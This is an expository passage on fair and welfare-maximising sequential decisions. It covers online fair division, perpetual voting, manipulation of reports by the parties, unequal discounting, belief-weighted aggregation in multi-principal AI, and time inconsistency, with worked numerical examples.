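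PACE stores only a few numbers per party and doesn't require knowing the distribution of items. But the analysis scales each party's values so that an average item is worth 1 to that party, and the limits on the multipliers depend on this scale. A designer therefore needs a rough idea of how much each party values an average item. The guarantee also depends on items arriving at random. Gao and colleagues give an example where, without random arrivals, any rule can produce an arbitrarily poor allocation.

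### Nash welfare in the worst case

When the future may not resemble the past, a designer can test a rule on the worst possible sequence of values. These values are usually imagined as chosen by an adversary, an opponent who tries to make the rule fail. An adaptive adversary sees who received each item before choosing the next values, while an oblivious adversary knows the rule but must fix all the values in advance.

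Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2020), in *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions*, study items that the planner can split. They measure a rule by its competitive ratio, which is the largest value, over all sequences of items, of the highest Nash welfare possible in hindsight divided by the rule's Nash welfare. Splitting every item equally among $N$ parties has a ratio of at most $N$, because each party gets $1/N$ of every item and no allocation could give it more than all of them. Without information about the future, no rule can do substantially better when there are at least as many items as parties.

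The greedy rule without an added constant also has a ratio of order $N$. It gives large shares to parties that have little so far, even when they barely value the current item and others value it highly. Banerjee and colleagues correct this with one prediction per party, $\tilde V_i$, which estimates what all the items together will be worth to that party. Their Set-Aside Greedy algorithm divides each item into two halves:

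- It splits one half equally, which guarantees each party $1/(2N)$ of its value for everything.
- It allocates the other half greedily, but starts each party's record at $\tilde V_i/(2N)$ instead of zero, to reflect the share already promised to it.

With accurate predictions, the competitive ratio is at most $\ln(2N)$ for $N$ parties, or about 5.3 for 100 parties, and also at most $\ln(2T)$ for $T$ items. If the predictions for everyone are ten times too high, the bound is multiplied by ten, but if they are ten times too low, it rises by only about 2.3. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no rule with the same information can do much better than logarithmic growth.

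In the four-round example, the correct predictions are 10 for A and 8 for B, so the records start at 2.5 and 2. If the items are divisible, Set-Aside Greedy reaches totals of about (5.25, 4.63), with a product of 24.3. The ordinary greedy rule still gets 24, and the best plan in hindsight still gets 32. The predictions therefore help little on this mild sequence, although they give strong protection in the worst case.

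Egalitarian welfare is harder to guarantee. Even with perfect predictions, no rule can have a competitive ratio better than order $\sqrt{N}$. The proof for nine parties uses three groups of three. Each group first sees an item that all three members value at 1/2. Two members later each get an item that nobody else wants, but the third, unlucky member has to share a final item with the unlucky members of the other two groups. The planner cannot tell in advance who will be unlucky, so it can do no better than split each group's first item equally, which leaves the unlucky parties with 1/3 each. With hindsight, it would give them their group's first item, and everyone would have at least 1/2. With 10,000 parties arranged in the same way, the unlucky ones get 0.01 instead of at least 0.5.

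### Vanishing envy

If items are indivisible, some envy is unavoidable, because an item that two parties want can go to only one of them. In *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) ask whether the largest envy between any two parties can grow more slowly than the number of items. Each item is worth between 0 and 1 to each party, and an adaptive adversary chooses the values.

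If every item goes to a party chosen uniformly at random, envy per item tends to zero, because the expected maximum envy over $T$ items and $n$ parties is at most of order $\sqrt{T \log T/n}$. No rule can guarantee much less, even if it uses the record. Some natural rules that use the record fail badly, including giving each item to the most envious party.

Memory can still help in ordinary cases. Random allocation does worst when every item is worth 1 to everyone. With two parties and 10,000 such items, it leaves an average envy of about 80, while taking turns leaves none. Benade and colleagues give a deterministic rule that matches random allocation's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. At each step, the rule estimates the risk of large envy if all later items were allocated at random, and gives the current item to the recipient who keeps that estimate lowest.

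Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, show that the result depends strongly on the adversary. The table omits constant factors and treats the number of parties as fixed.

| How the values arise | Lowest maximum envy a rule can guarantee | Growth term for a million items |
|---|---|---|
| An adaptive adversary chooses them | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
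| An oblivious adversary chooses them | about $\sqrt{\log T}$, with high probability | 3.7 |
| Every value is an independent draw from one distribution | a constant, with high probability | 1 |

For independent draws, their rule ignores past allocations for most of the run and gives each item to whoever values it most. It uses roughly the last $\sqrt{T}\log T$ items to correct the envy that has built up. For a million items, this is about 14,000, or 1.4 per cent. The planner has to know when the run will end, but it can delay compensation until near the end without losing much total value.

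Low envy is not enough, since random allocation often gives items to people who hardly want them. According to Banerjee and colleagues, *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (Zeng and Psomas, 2019) proves that, even against an adversary that does not react, no rule can guarantee envy as low as random allocation's while leaving everyone at least as well off and someone better off.

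### A weaker standard also fails

Proportionality up to one item is a much weaker requirement than low envy, and Chen's algorithm always meets it if the planner knows every future item. Neoh and Teh (2026) prove in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* that a planner who knows nothing about future items cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of it against an adaptive adversary, even at the end of the run. This remains true if each party may add two items, or a hundred. It also remains true if the planner knows how many items will come, or that at most two parties will want each one.

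The proof reduces the problem to two parties and tracks each party's margin above the required minimum, measured relative to the best item that party did not receive. The adversary repeatedly lowers one party's margin while returning the other's to a controlled range. Eventually both margins are so small that, when both parties want the last item, the party that does not receive it falls below the minimum.

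The result changes if the planner knows the highest value that each party will place on any one item. With this information, Neoh and Teh's rule guarantees 19/30 of the standard for any number of parties, whereas the best earlier guarantee was $1/n$. The planner still does not know when the valuable item will arrive or what the other items are worth. For a food bank, some idea of each charity's largest likely need may therefore matter as much as an exact record of past deliveries.

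### Shared decisions and perpetual voting

Some repeated decisions, such as a club's choice of film each week, affect everyone at once. *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2017) studies greedy rules for maximising long-run Nash welfare in such cases. The proportional-fair version picks the option with the highest sum of $v_i/x_i$ over all parties. Another version picks the option that most increases the sum of logarithms.

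These two versions always agree when each item goes to one party, but they can disagree on shared decisions. Suppose two people have totals of 1 each, and the options are worth (4, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The sums of ratios are 4 and 3, so the proportional-fair rule picks the first option. The new totals would be (5, 1) or (2.5, 2.5), with products of 5 and 6.25, so the logarithmic rule picks the second. The difference shrinks as totals grow, because each new reward becomes small relative to them.

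People often find it easier to say which options they approve of than to put numbers on them. Martin Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020) studies rules that use these approvals to make repeated decisions, taking past decisions into account. Voters who did not approve of the chosen option gain weight relative to those who did. One such rule gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of past decisions the voter approved of.

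Suppose three members of a club always want comedies and two always want documentaries. A majority vote would pick a comedy every week. Under the weighted rule, comedies win the first week by 3 to 2, but each comedy fan's weight then falls to 1/2, so documentaries win the second week by 2 to 1.5. After five weeks the club has seen three comedies and two documentaries, in proportion to the sizes of the groups. The rule needs only one counter per voter, but it counts trivial and important wins equally.

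### How parties can exploit the record

All of these rules rely on what the parties report, and a rule with memory gives them two reasons to lie. A party can exaggerate its value for the current item to win it, or hide a benefit to keep its priority for later.

Under the greedy logarithm rule, a party gains almost nothing by doubling every report, because its recorded total doubles along with its current value. Exaggerating only some reports can help, especially near the end, when no time is left for the inflated total to count against the party. In round 4 of the earlier example, A values the item at 1 but could report 3. Its ratio would be 3/5 against B's 2/5, so A would win the item. The true totals would then be (5, 4) instead of (4, 6), and their product would fall from 24 to 20.

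Lying does not always reduce welfare. If A reports 11 instead of 4 in round 2, A wins that item and B wins the last two. The true totals are then (8, 4), which is the best possible outcome. A planner could not count on this, because it happens only when the plan that benefits A is also the better one.

The Like rule for food banks illustrates the conflict between memory and honesty. It gives each item to a random party among those who say they want it, regardless of what they received before. Honesty is always optimal for a party that values each item independently of the others, because what it says about one item affects only its chance of getting that item. But Neoh and Teh note that the final envy can grow without limit, even with two parties who value every item at 0 or 1.

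The Balanced Like rule chooses only among interested parties who have received the fewest items so far. Benade and colleagues report that when each party values each item at 0 or 1, this memory guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. However, the rule can also reward lying. Suppose three items arrive, each worth 1 to whoever wants it. Ana and Ben want the first, Ana and Cara the second, and Ana and Ben the third. If everyone is honest, Ana expects 1.125 items. If she says she does not want the first, Ben gets it and has lower priority later, so Ana expects 1.25.

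Voters can do the same thing. Suppose all five club members like this week's film. If the two documentary fans pretend to oppose it, it still wins, and they keep their full weight. The next week they beat the comedy fans 2 to 1.5. If they had voted honestly, they would have lost 1 to 1.5. The trick is risky, because the popular film could lose if too many people tried it.

Much of the theory does not address whether people report their values honestly. Banerjee and colleagues assume that everyone's values are public, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether PACE gives parties any reason to be honest. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) proposes a different kind of record, in which people do not report values but bid for priority with credits called karma, which they gain when they yield to others. An inflated bid uses up credits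 that the bidder could have spent later. The paper argues that such a system can maximise long-run Nash welfare in a trustworthy way when the interaction continues indefinitely. If everyone knows which round is the last, people have no reason to hold back their bids in that round, because leftover credits will be worthless.

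## Unequal discount rates and beliefs as further sources of history dependence

Most of the memory described so far is needed because the welfare function is nonlinear. A planner that adds up the parties' returns may also need memory if the parties discount the future at different rates or disagree about what is likely to happen. This planner can ignore past rewards because its objective is a sum, but the weight it gives each party's future returns changes over time.

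### When to expand a hotel

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel with two owners, Alice and Bob. Each earns $3 million a year if they leave the hotel as it is. In any year they can expand it, which costs each $1 million that year and then earns each $6 million a year forever. The owners receive identical rewards, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

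In millions of dollars, never expanding is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob, while expanding at once is worth 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Expanding therefore gains Alice 2 and costs Bob 2.5. If they wait $k$ years first, each owner discounts that gain or loss by $k$ years, so total welfare is

$$13.5 + 2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k - 2.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k .$$

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
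|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years. A deterministic stationary policy cannot do this, because the hotel is in the same state every year until the owners expand it. Randomising by expanding with probability 1/4 each year raises the total only a little, to 13.67, and no stationary policy does better than about 13.68.

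The best action changes because Alice's weight grows relative to Bob's. Each year, the weight on Alice's future rewards falls by a third and the weight on Bob's falls by two thirds, so Alice's relative weight doubles. Delaying the expansion by a year always lowers Alice's discounted total by about 0.67 and raises Bob's by about 1.67, both measured from the year of the decision. At the start, Bob's gain is larger. After one year, Alice's loss counts double, as 1.33, which is still less than 1.67. After two years it counts as 2.67, so expanding is better than waiting. With one shared discount factor, the relative weights would never change, and a stationary policy would be enough.

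### Counting steps is enough

When discount factors are unequal, a policy needs to depend on the date but not on what anyone has received. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is deterministic, depends only on the state and the date, and becomes stationary after a finite number of steps.

Bahmani and colleagues show how to find such a policy efficiently. Their algorithm starts with the long run, when the most patient party's weight dwarfs everyone else's. It finds the actions that are best for that party, and breaks ties in favour of the next most patient party, and so on. It then works out how long any other action could be worth taking. Suppose an action gains a party with discount factor $\lambda_2$ an amount $G$ and costs a more patient party, with factor $\lambda_1$, an amount $L$. The action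 stops being worthwhile after about

$$\frac{\ln(G/L)}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_2)}$$

steps. For leaving the hotel alone, this is $\ln 2.5 / \ln 2 \approx 1.3$, so the owners should expand from step 2 onwards. Once the algorithm reaches a date after which no such action can pay, it plans backwards from there, as it would from a deadline.

If the discount factors are not too close together, the policy needs only polynomial memory and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time. With factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the same gains and losses would take 87 steps to change places. In an example with factors of 100/199 and 101/201, both about 0.5025, the algorithm has to plan 120,324 steps ahead. This extreme case matters little in practice, because a planner that used 100/199 for both parties could follow a stationary policy and lose less than 0.001 in total welfare.

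Requiring a stationary policy makes the problem harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two parties who receive identical rewards. In their proof, the agent can reach the same state after two or three steps, and the best action there depends on how many steps it took. A stationary policy must take the same action in both cases, and finding the best combination of actions is as hard as solving a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables.

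### Why a single reward function cannot represent the parties

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that a designer cannot, in general, avoid counting by writing one combined reward for each state and action. Besides Harsanyi's assumptions, the proof assumes that the planner gives every party some influence and ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow.

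The core of the proof calculates the same difference in the planner's value in two ways. The planner's value is Harsanyi's weighted sum of the parties' values, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, plus a constant. If the planner also has a fixed reward function, its value satisfies a Bellman equation with some discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose party 2 values two plans for tomorrow equally, while party 1 values one of them more by $D$. Today, that difference is worth $w_1\gamma_1 D$ to the planner under the weighted sum, because party 1 discounts it by $\gamma_1$. Under the planner's Bellman equation, it is worth $\gamma w_1 D$. The two agree only if $\gamma = \gamma_1$, and the same argument with the parties swapped requires $\gamma = \gamma_2$.

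Pitis solves this by letting the weights change over time. After every step, the planner multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor, which requires storing one extra number per party. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so a step counter can replace them. Pitis also allows a party's discount factor to vary with the state and action. The weights then depend on past states and actions, so a step counter is not enough.

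An example with work and play shows the effect of changing the weights. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always working scores 3, while playing for one day and then working forever scores 3.2, the best possible score. But an agent that starts afresh each morning with equal weights will play every day, always planning to start work the next day, and score only 1. If it instead updates the weights after the first day to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, working from then on scores 2.70 and playing for one more day first scores 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

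### Compromise discount factors and fixed start dates

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, find the same difficulty in groups that share a stream of consumption. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. If they add their discounted utilities, they prefer 10 units today (a total of 20) to 15 tomorrow (19.5). If both options come a day later, they prefer to wait for the 15 (13.35) rather than take the 10 (13).

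Giving the group an average discount factor would remove the reversal, but it can override a unanimous preference. Suppose one person cares only about today and another weights three days equally. Both prefer the stream (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10), by 11 to 10 and 31 to 30. A planner with the average discount factor of 0.5 prefers (10, 10, 10), by 17.5 to 17. Jackson and Yariv prove that any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent by their definition must use one party's discount factor, which makes that party a dictator if everyone's factor is different.

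Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this definition is too strict. It requires the group's preferences to stay the same when the options move into the future, and it implicitly assumes that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A planner can give every party influence and still keep to its plan if it measures everyone's discounting from a fixed start date, which produces the same changing weights as Pitis's solution. Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore rules out a single discount factor that represents everybody, but not consistent planning for several parties.

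Millner and Heal defend the fixed start date with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. The planner gives each an equal share. Ada spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then started afresh with equal weights, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would consider unfair.

The choice is less clear when the parties change. In the hotel, Alice's future counts 1,024 times as much as Bob's after ten years. Bob may accept this at the start, because he cares little about events that far away, but in year ten his remaining income will matter to him as much as ever. Pitis objects more generally that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever, and suggests mixing some of the original weights back in at every step so that the influence of early preferences fades. If the share of original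 weights is small enough, the work-and-play agent still plays once and then works.

### Weights that follow the parties' forecasts

Disagreement about probabilities changes the weights in a different way. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) study Pareto-optimal policies for a machine that acts for two parties with different goals and beliefs. The parties choose the policy before the machine observes anything, and each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would look better to one party without looking worse to the other.

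If the machine may choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$ for some pair of weights, where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the expectation under party $i$'s beliefs and $U_i$ is that party's utility. Suppose the machine observes $o$ before it acts. The sum then splits into one term for each possible observation:

$$\sum_o \Bigl( w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o] \Bigr).$$

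The machine can choose a different action for each observation, so it should maximise each term separately. After observing $o$, it therefore gives party $i$ a weight of $w_i P_i(o)$, the original weight multiplied by the probability that the party assigned to $o$. The theorem extends this to any number of steps, with $P_i$ as the probability of everything observed so far, given the machine's actions. If the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and Harsanyi's fixed weights still apply.

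The papers illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between two people, again called Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If it is green, Bob gets it. Each expects 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from always splitting, and Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can achieve this.

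Milder disagreements can build up over several observations. Suppose the robot instead sees two lights flash before it cuts the cake. Alice thinks that each is red with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and Bob thinks 0.4. After one red flash the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and splitting the cake is still best. After two red flashes the weights are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, so Alice has 69 per cent of the weight, which is more than the two-thirds she needs to get the whole cake. The robot therefore has to remember the flashes, and cannot rely on a schedule that depends only on time. If the parties also discount differently, the two effects multiply, and party $i$'s weight after $t$ steps is $w_i\,\gamma_i^t\,P_i(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.

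### Losing influence after a bad forecast

A party whose forecasts fail loses influence over every later decision, and it may come to regret the agreement. A party that assigned zero probability to an event permanently loses all its weight if the event happens.

The machine serves the better forecaster's goals as well as relying on that party's predictions, which Critch admits is "a little counterintuitive." It does this only because the parties want a Pareto-optimal policy. Critch interprets the changing weights as bets that both parties expect to win. If they refuse such bets, they give up a policy that each prefers at the time of the agreement. Critch and Russell think making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still uphold the contract once they know who has won.

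This defence explains why the parties would sign, but it does not show that the policy serves them well. Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while betting on its colour gives them 30 whichever colour it is. They both expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree, and they cannot both be right. The bet also leaves one party with nothing in every run, as can happen when welfare is applied to expected returns. Pitis notes that such a bargain is socially suboptimal when the machine has more information than the parties, and recommends trying to reconcile their probabilities first.

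The theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch leaves open how they should share information beforehand and how to get them to report their beliefs honestly. In the cake example, Alice can gain by hiding her confidence. If she claims to think that red and green are equally likely, she still gets the whole cake when it is red, but the robot now splits it when it is green. Judged by each person's real beliefs, Alice's expected utility rises from 27 to 29 and Bob's falls from 27 to 18, less than he would get if the robot always split the cake.

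## When a welfare-maximising planner abandons its own plan

In the example of work and play, an agent that starts afresh each morning always plans to begin work tomorrow and never does. Its objective is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan at the start is no longer best when the planner applies the same objective later. Unequal discounting causes the inconsistency in this example, but a planner with one discount factor, a correct model and no outside pressure can also abandon its plan if its welfare function is nonlinear.

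Halfway through a run, "the same objective" can mean several things. The planner may count the rewards that the parties already have, or only those still to come. It may average over everything that could have happened, or only over what can still happen. These choices don't affect which plan is best under a weighted sum with one discount factor, but they can under other welfare functions. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) make the same point about attitudes to risk, arguing that whether a plan stays optimal depends on the risk measure the planner uses at each later stage.

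Time consistency can also be weak or strong. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (Hungerländer, 2008) defines both kinds for games, and the definitions apply equally to a single planner. A plan is weakly time consistent if the rest of it is still optimal for a planner who has followed it so far. It is strongly time consistent if the rest is still optimal whatever the planner did before. In Ana and Ben's household, the timetable of cake one week and lemon tart the next is only weakly consistent. If the assistant buys tart by mistake in the first week, following the timetable means buying tart again, which leads to (2, 8). A policy that depends on the totals would correct the mistake by buying cake in the second week, which leads to (5, 5).

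### Counting past rewards keeps the plan optimal

Suppose the planner maximises the expected welfare of realised returns and keeps counting what the parties have received. After $t$ steps the run has produced some history $h$, with probability $P(h)$ and accumulated rewards $\mathbf{R}_h$. If $\mathbf{F}$ stands for the rewards still to come, the planner's original objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{G})] = \sum_h P(h)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[W(\mathbf{R}_h + \gamma^{t}\mathbf{F}) \mid h\bigr].$$

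Each history has its own term, and the planner can choose what to do after one history without affecting the others. If a different continuation scored better after some history $h$ that can occur, including it in the original plan would have raised the plan's score by $P(h)$ times the improvement, so the plan could not have been the best one. The planner therefore never has a reason to change course. If it calculates the plan by working backwards on the augmented state, the plan is also best after histories that only a mistake could produce, so it is strongly consistent.

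Per-period welfare is safe for the same reason, because it adds up scores that later decisions cannot change.

### Forgetting past rewards reverses the choice

The argument fails if the planner applies the welfare function only to future rewards. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two parties who have received (0, 10) so far. The planner can now add either (1, 1) or (10, 0).

| Scoring rule | Add (1, 1) | Add (10, 0) | Better choice |
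|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the full totals | 1 × 11 = 11 | 10 × 10 = 100 | (10, 0) |
| Product of the future rewards alone | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 0 = 0 | (1, 1) |

A planner gives the second party 10 in the first half of a run and intends to give the first party 10 in the second half. If it has no memory of the first half, it will drop the plan and choose (1, 1), because that split is perfectly balanced when the second half is considered alone. The parties will end with totals of (1, 11).

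Under Nash welfare, ignoring past totals can reverse a planner's choice even when those totals are equal. With past totals of (10, 10), adding (10, 0) gives a product of 200 and adding (1, 1) gives 121, but a planner who counts only future gains prefers (1, 1) because it compares products of 0 and 1. Egalitarian welfare ranks the two options the same way whether or not the planner counts equal past totals, since the ranking depends only on the difference between the parties' totals.

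This sort of forgetting is easy to build into a system by accident. It happens when an organisation restarts its planning software each quarter with the totals at zero, or when a controller recalculates its plan from future costs alone.

### Expected returns after the coin has landed

Remembering past rewards does not stop a planner that applies welfare to expected returns from abandoning its plan. In the earlier choice between a coin and a sure split of (0.45, 0.45), suppose the planner may still switch to the split after seeing the coin. The coin's Nash welfare is 0.5 before the toss but 0 once it lands, so the planner tosses it and then switches, whichever side came up. Nobody has received anything by then, so the record of rewards is the same just after the toss as before it.

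The objective $W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$ does not divide into a separate term for each history. Before the toss, giving everything to A on heads looks acceptable because B gets everything on tails. After heads, the planner's average no longer includes tails, so nothing offsets B's loss. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) lists nonlinear functions of expectations among the standard sources of time inconsistency. The usual example is an investor who penalises the variance of a portfolio.

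The robot taxi's planner can abandon its plan in the middle of a route. With three steps left, the plan with the highest Nash welfare of expected returns tosses a fair coin between staying in A, for (3, 0), and crossing to B at once, for (0, 2). Its expected returns are (1.5, 1), which score about 1.22, while the balanced plan scores 1. Suppose the coin selects A and the taxi has served one ride there. Two more rides in A would lead to (3, 0), which now scores 0, but crossing leads to (1, 1), which scores 1. The planner would now cross, even though it has counted every ride correctly.

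Such changes of mind can waste goods. Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments, which describe trades that look attractive one at a time but together leave the agent worse off. Suppose the planner starts with the split rather than the coin, and every swap uses up 2 per cent of the goods. The planner swaps the split for the coin, because 0.49 is more than 0.45, and after the toss swaps back. Each party ends with about 0.43 however the coin lands, but would have had 0.45 if the planner had kept the split. A planner who foresees the second swap will refuse the first, so the argument works only against a planner who does not look ahead.

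Information can hurt this planner too. If somebody reveals how the coin will land before the planner chooses, the best available score falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, accept that people who value fair chances will sometimes avoid information, and do not consider this irrational. Someone using a coin to treat two people fairly should not find out the result before deciding who gets heads. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note a related difficulty in economics: the standard models of saving and investment cannot combine time consistency, separate attitudes to risk and to time, and indifference to when risks resolve.

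### The mother who tosses a coin

The best-known defence of sticking to the plan comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues retell its example in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2018). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss. Ben then points out that, by their mother's own standards, tossing again would be better than giving the treat to Abby. The mother refuses because Ben has already had his chance.

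Ben is right if the mother applies Nash welfare only to expected future returns, because giving the treat to Abby scores 0 and another toss scores 0.5. But the loser of the next toss could make the same argument, so a mother who always accepted it would never give the treat to either child. In her actual reply, she assumes that the chance Ben has already had counts as a benefit to him, even though he lost. An agent who keeps judging its choices from the point of view of the original plan is called resolute.

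A resolute mother rejects consequentialism, which in decision theory is the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson think she is entitled to, because they hold that a chance of getting something is valuable in itself and that the toss has already given both children that value. If she tossed again after Abby won, Ben's overall chance would rise to three quarters and Abby's would fall to one quarter, so the second toss would undo the fairness of the first.

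That calculation assumes she would toss again only if Abby won. If she would toss again whoever won, each child's chance would stay at one half, so the second toss would be pointless but not unfair. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, that Abby owns the treat once she has won it, which covers both cases.

They also describe a version in which the temptation is stronger. A planner can give a good to R, or toss a coin to decide whether B or G gets it, which slightly reduces its value to the winner. Suppose the good is worth 1, or 0.9 after a toss, and the planner uses a generalised Gini function with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Before the toss, the expected returns from tossing are (0, 0.45, 0.45), which score 0.225, while giving the good to R scores 0.2. After the toss, giving it to the winner scores only 0.18, so the planner would now rather give it to R, who was not in the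 draw. A planner who foresees this and cannot commit to the result will skip the toss and give the good to R directly. Bradley and Stefánsson find that too pessimistic, because people regularly toss coins and respect the result. On their account, giving the good to R after the toss would destroy the benefit that B and G had already received, so a planner who values chances has a reason to follow through.

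A critic can reply that a lost toss gives the loser nothing. It is also unclear how far back the mother should look. If Ben's lost chance counts today, perhaps last week's toss should count too, along with all the other luck the children have had. A resolute planner therefore needs to decide when its plan began and remember which chances each party has had since then, because the accumulated rewards do not include this information.

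### What people do with lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues tested how people handle such choices in experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, twenty lottery tickets went to two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer allocated ten tickets, and the participant allocated the other ten.

In the most common pattern, participants used their tickets before the draw to offset the computer's, so that each family held ten in all. When they learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, and unexpectedly had a chance to revise, they divided those ten equally. If the computer gives all its tickets to family A, this pattern gives A a 75 per cent chance overall, with 50 per cent from the computer's tickets and 25 per cent from the revision.

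The reversals did not become rarer with experience. If people regarded them as mistakes, they should want to commit in advance, and roughly 40 per cent of participants did prefer commitment, while roughly 30 per cent preferred flexibility. However, those most likely to reverse disproportionately favoured flexibility, and some of those who preferred commitment may only have wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. Many participants also asked in advance for their tickets to be divided equally if one of those tickets won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that attitudes vary, but that people most commonly apply a simple rule, treating the families equally at each decision, and do not see the results as inconsistent.

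This is evidence about what people find fair at each moment, and it does not make a 75 per cent chance for family A any fairer. But it suggests that people's approval of a lottery beforehand does not reliably predict whether they will approve of its result.

### Myerson's timing effect

The timing of the decision can also favour one party. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, the planner can divide 8 units between Ana and Ben as it likes, and if it lands tails, Ana gets 6 and Ben gets 2.

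A planner who waits for the coin and then maximises Nash welfare chooses (4, 4) on heads, so Ana expects 5 and Ben expects 3. A planner who decides beforehand, using expected returns, chooses (2, 6) on heads to compensate Ben for his lower return on tails, so both expect 4. If heads comes up and this planner reconsiders, it will prefer (4, 4), which gives Ana more and Ben less.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which rules avoid this kind of effect. Let $F(S)$ be the returns that a rule selects from a set $S$ of possibilities, and suppose a fair coin decides between the sets $S$ and $T$. If the planner waits, the parties expect the average of $F(S)$ and $F(T)$. If it plans ahead, it chooses from the set of all averages, which we can write as $\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T$. Timing makes no difference to anyone if

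$$F\bigl(\tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 T\bigr) = \tfrac12 F(S) + \tfrac12 F(T),$$

and likewise for other odds. Myerson proves that a rule with this linearity property must be utilitarian, provided it never selects an outcome that the planner could improve for everyone.

A weaker condition, concavity, replaces the equality with an inequality: every party must expect at least as much when the planner decides early as when it waits. Myerson's other theorem adds the requirement that removing unchosen options should not change the choice, which leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Nash welfare meets the other requirements but fails concavity. In the example, early planning lowers Ana's expected return from 5 to 4.

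An egalitarian rule can satisfy concavity if it keeps the parties level and discards any surplus. In the example, it would reduce the returns after tails to (2, 2), so waiting gives expected returns of (3, 3) and planning ahead gives (4, 4). A planner who maximises the minimum but discards nothing behaves like the Nash planner here. The rule that discards surplus still departs from the plan after heads, when it moves from (2, 6) to (4, 4). Concavity therefore ensures that everyone can agree to plan early, but not that the planner will keep to the plan.

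### Commitment through fixed weights

One remedy is for the planner to convert its welfare function into fixed weights at the start. Let $\mathbf{x}^*$ be the expected returns of the best plan, and let each party's weight be the slope of the welfare function at that point:

$$w_i = \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x}^*).$$

If the planner may randomise, the original plan also maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose another achievable vector $\mathbf{x}$ had a higher weighted sum. The planner could follow the plan for $\mathbf{x}$ with a very small probability and the original plan otherwise. This would move the expected returns slightly from $\mathbf{x}^*$ towards $\mathbf{x}$. Welfare would rise because its slope in that direction is positive, which contradicts the fact that $\mathbf{x}^*$ maximises welfare.

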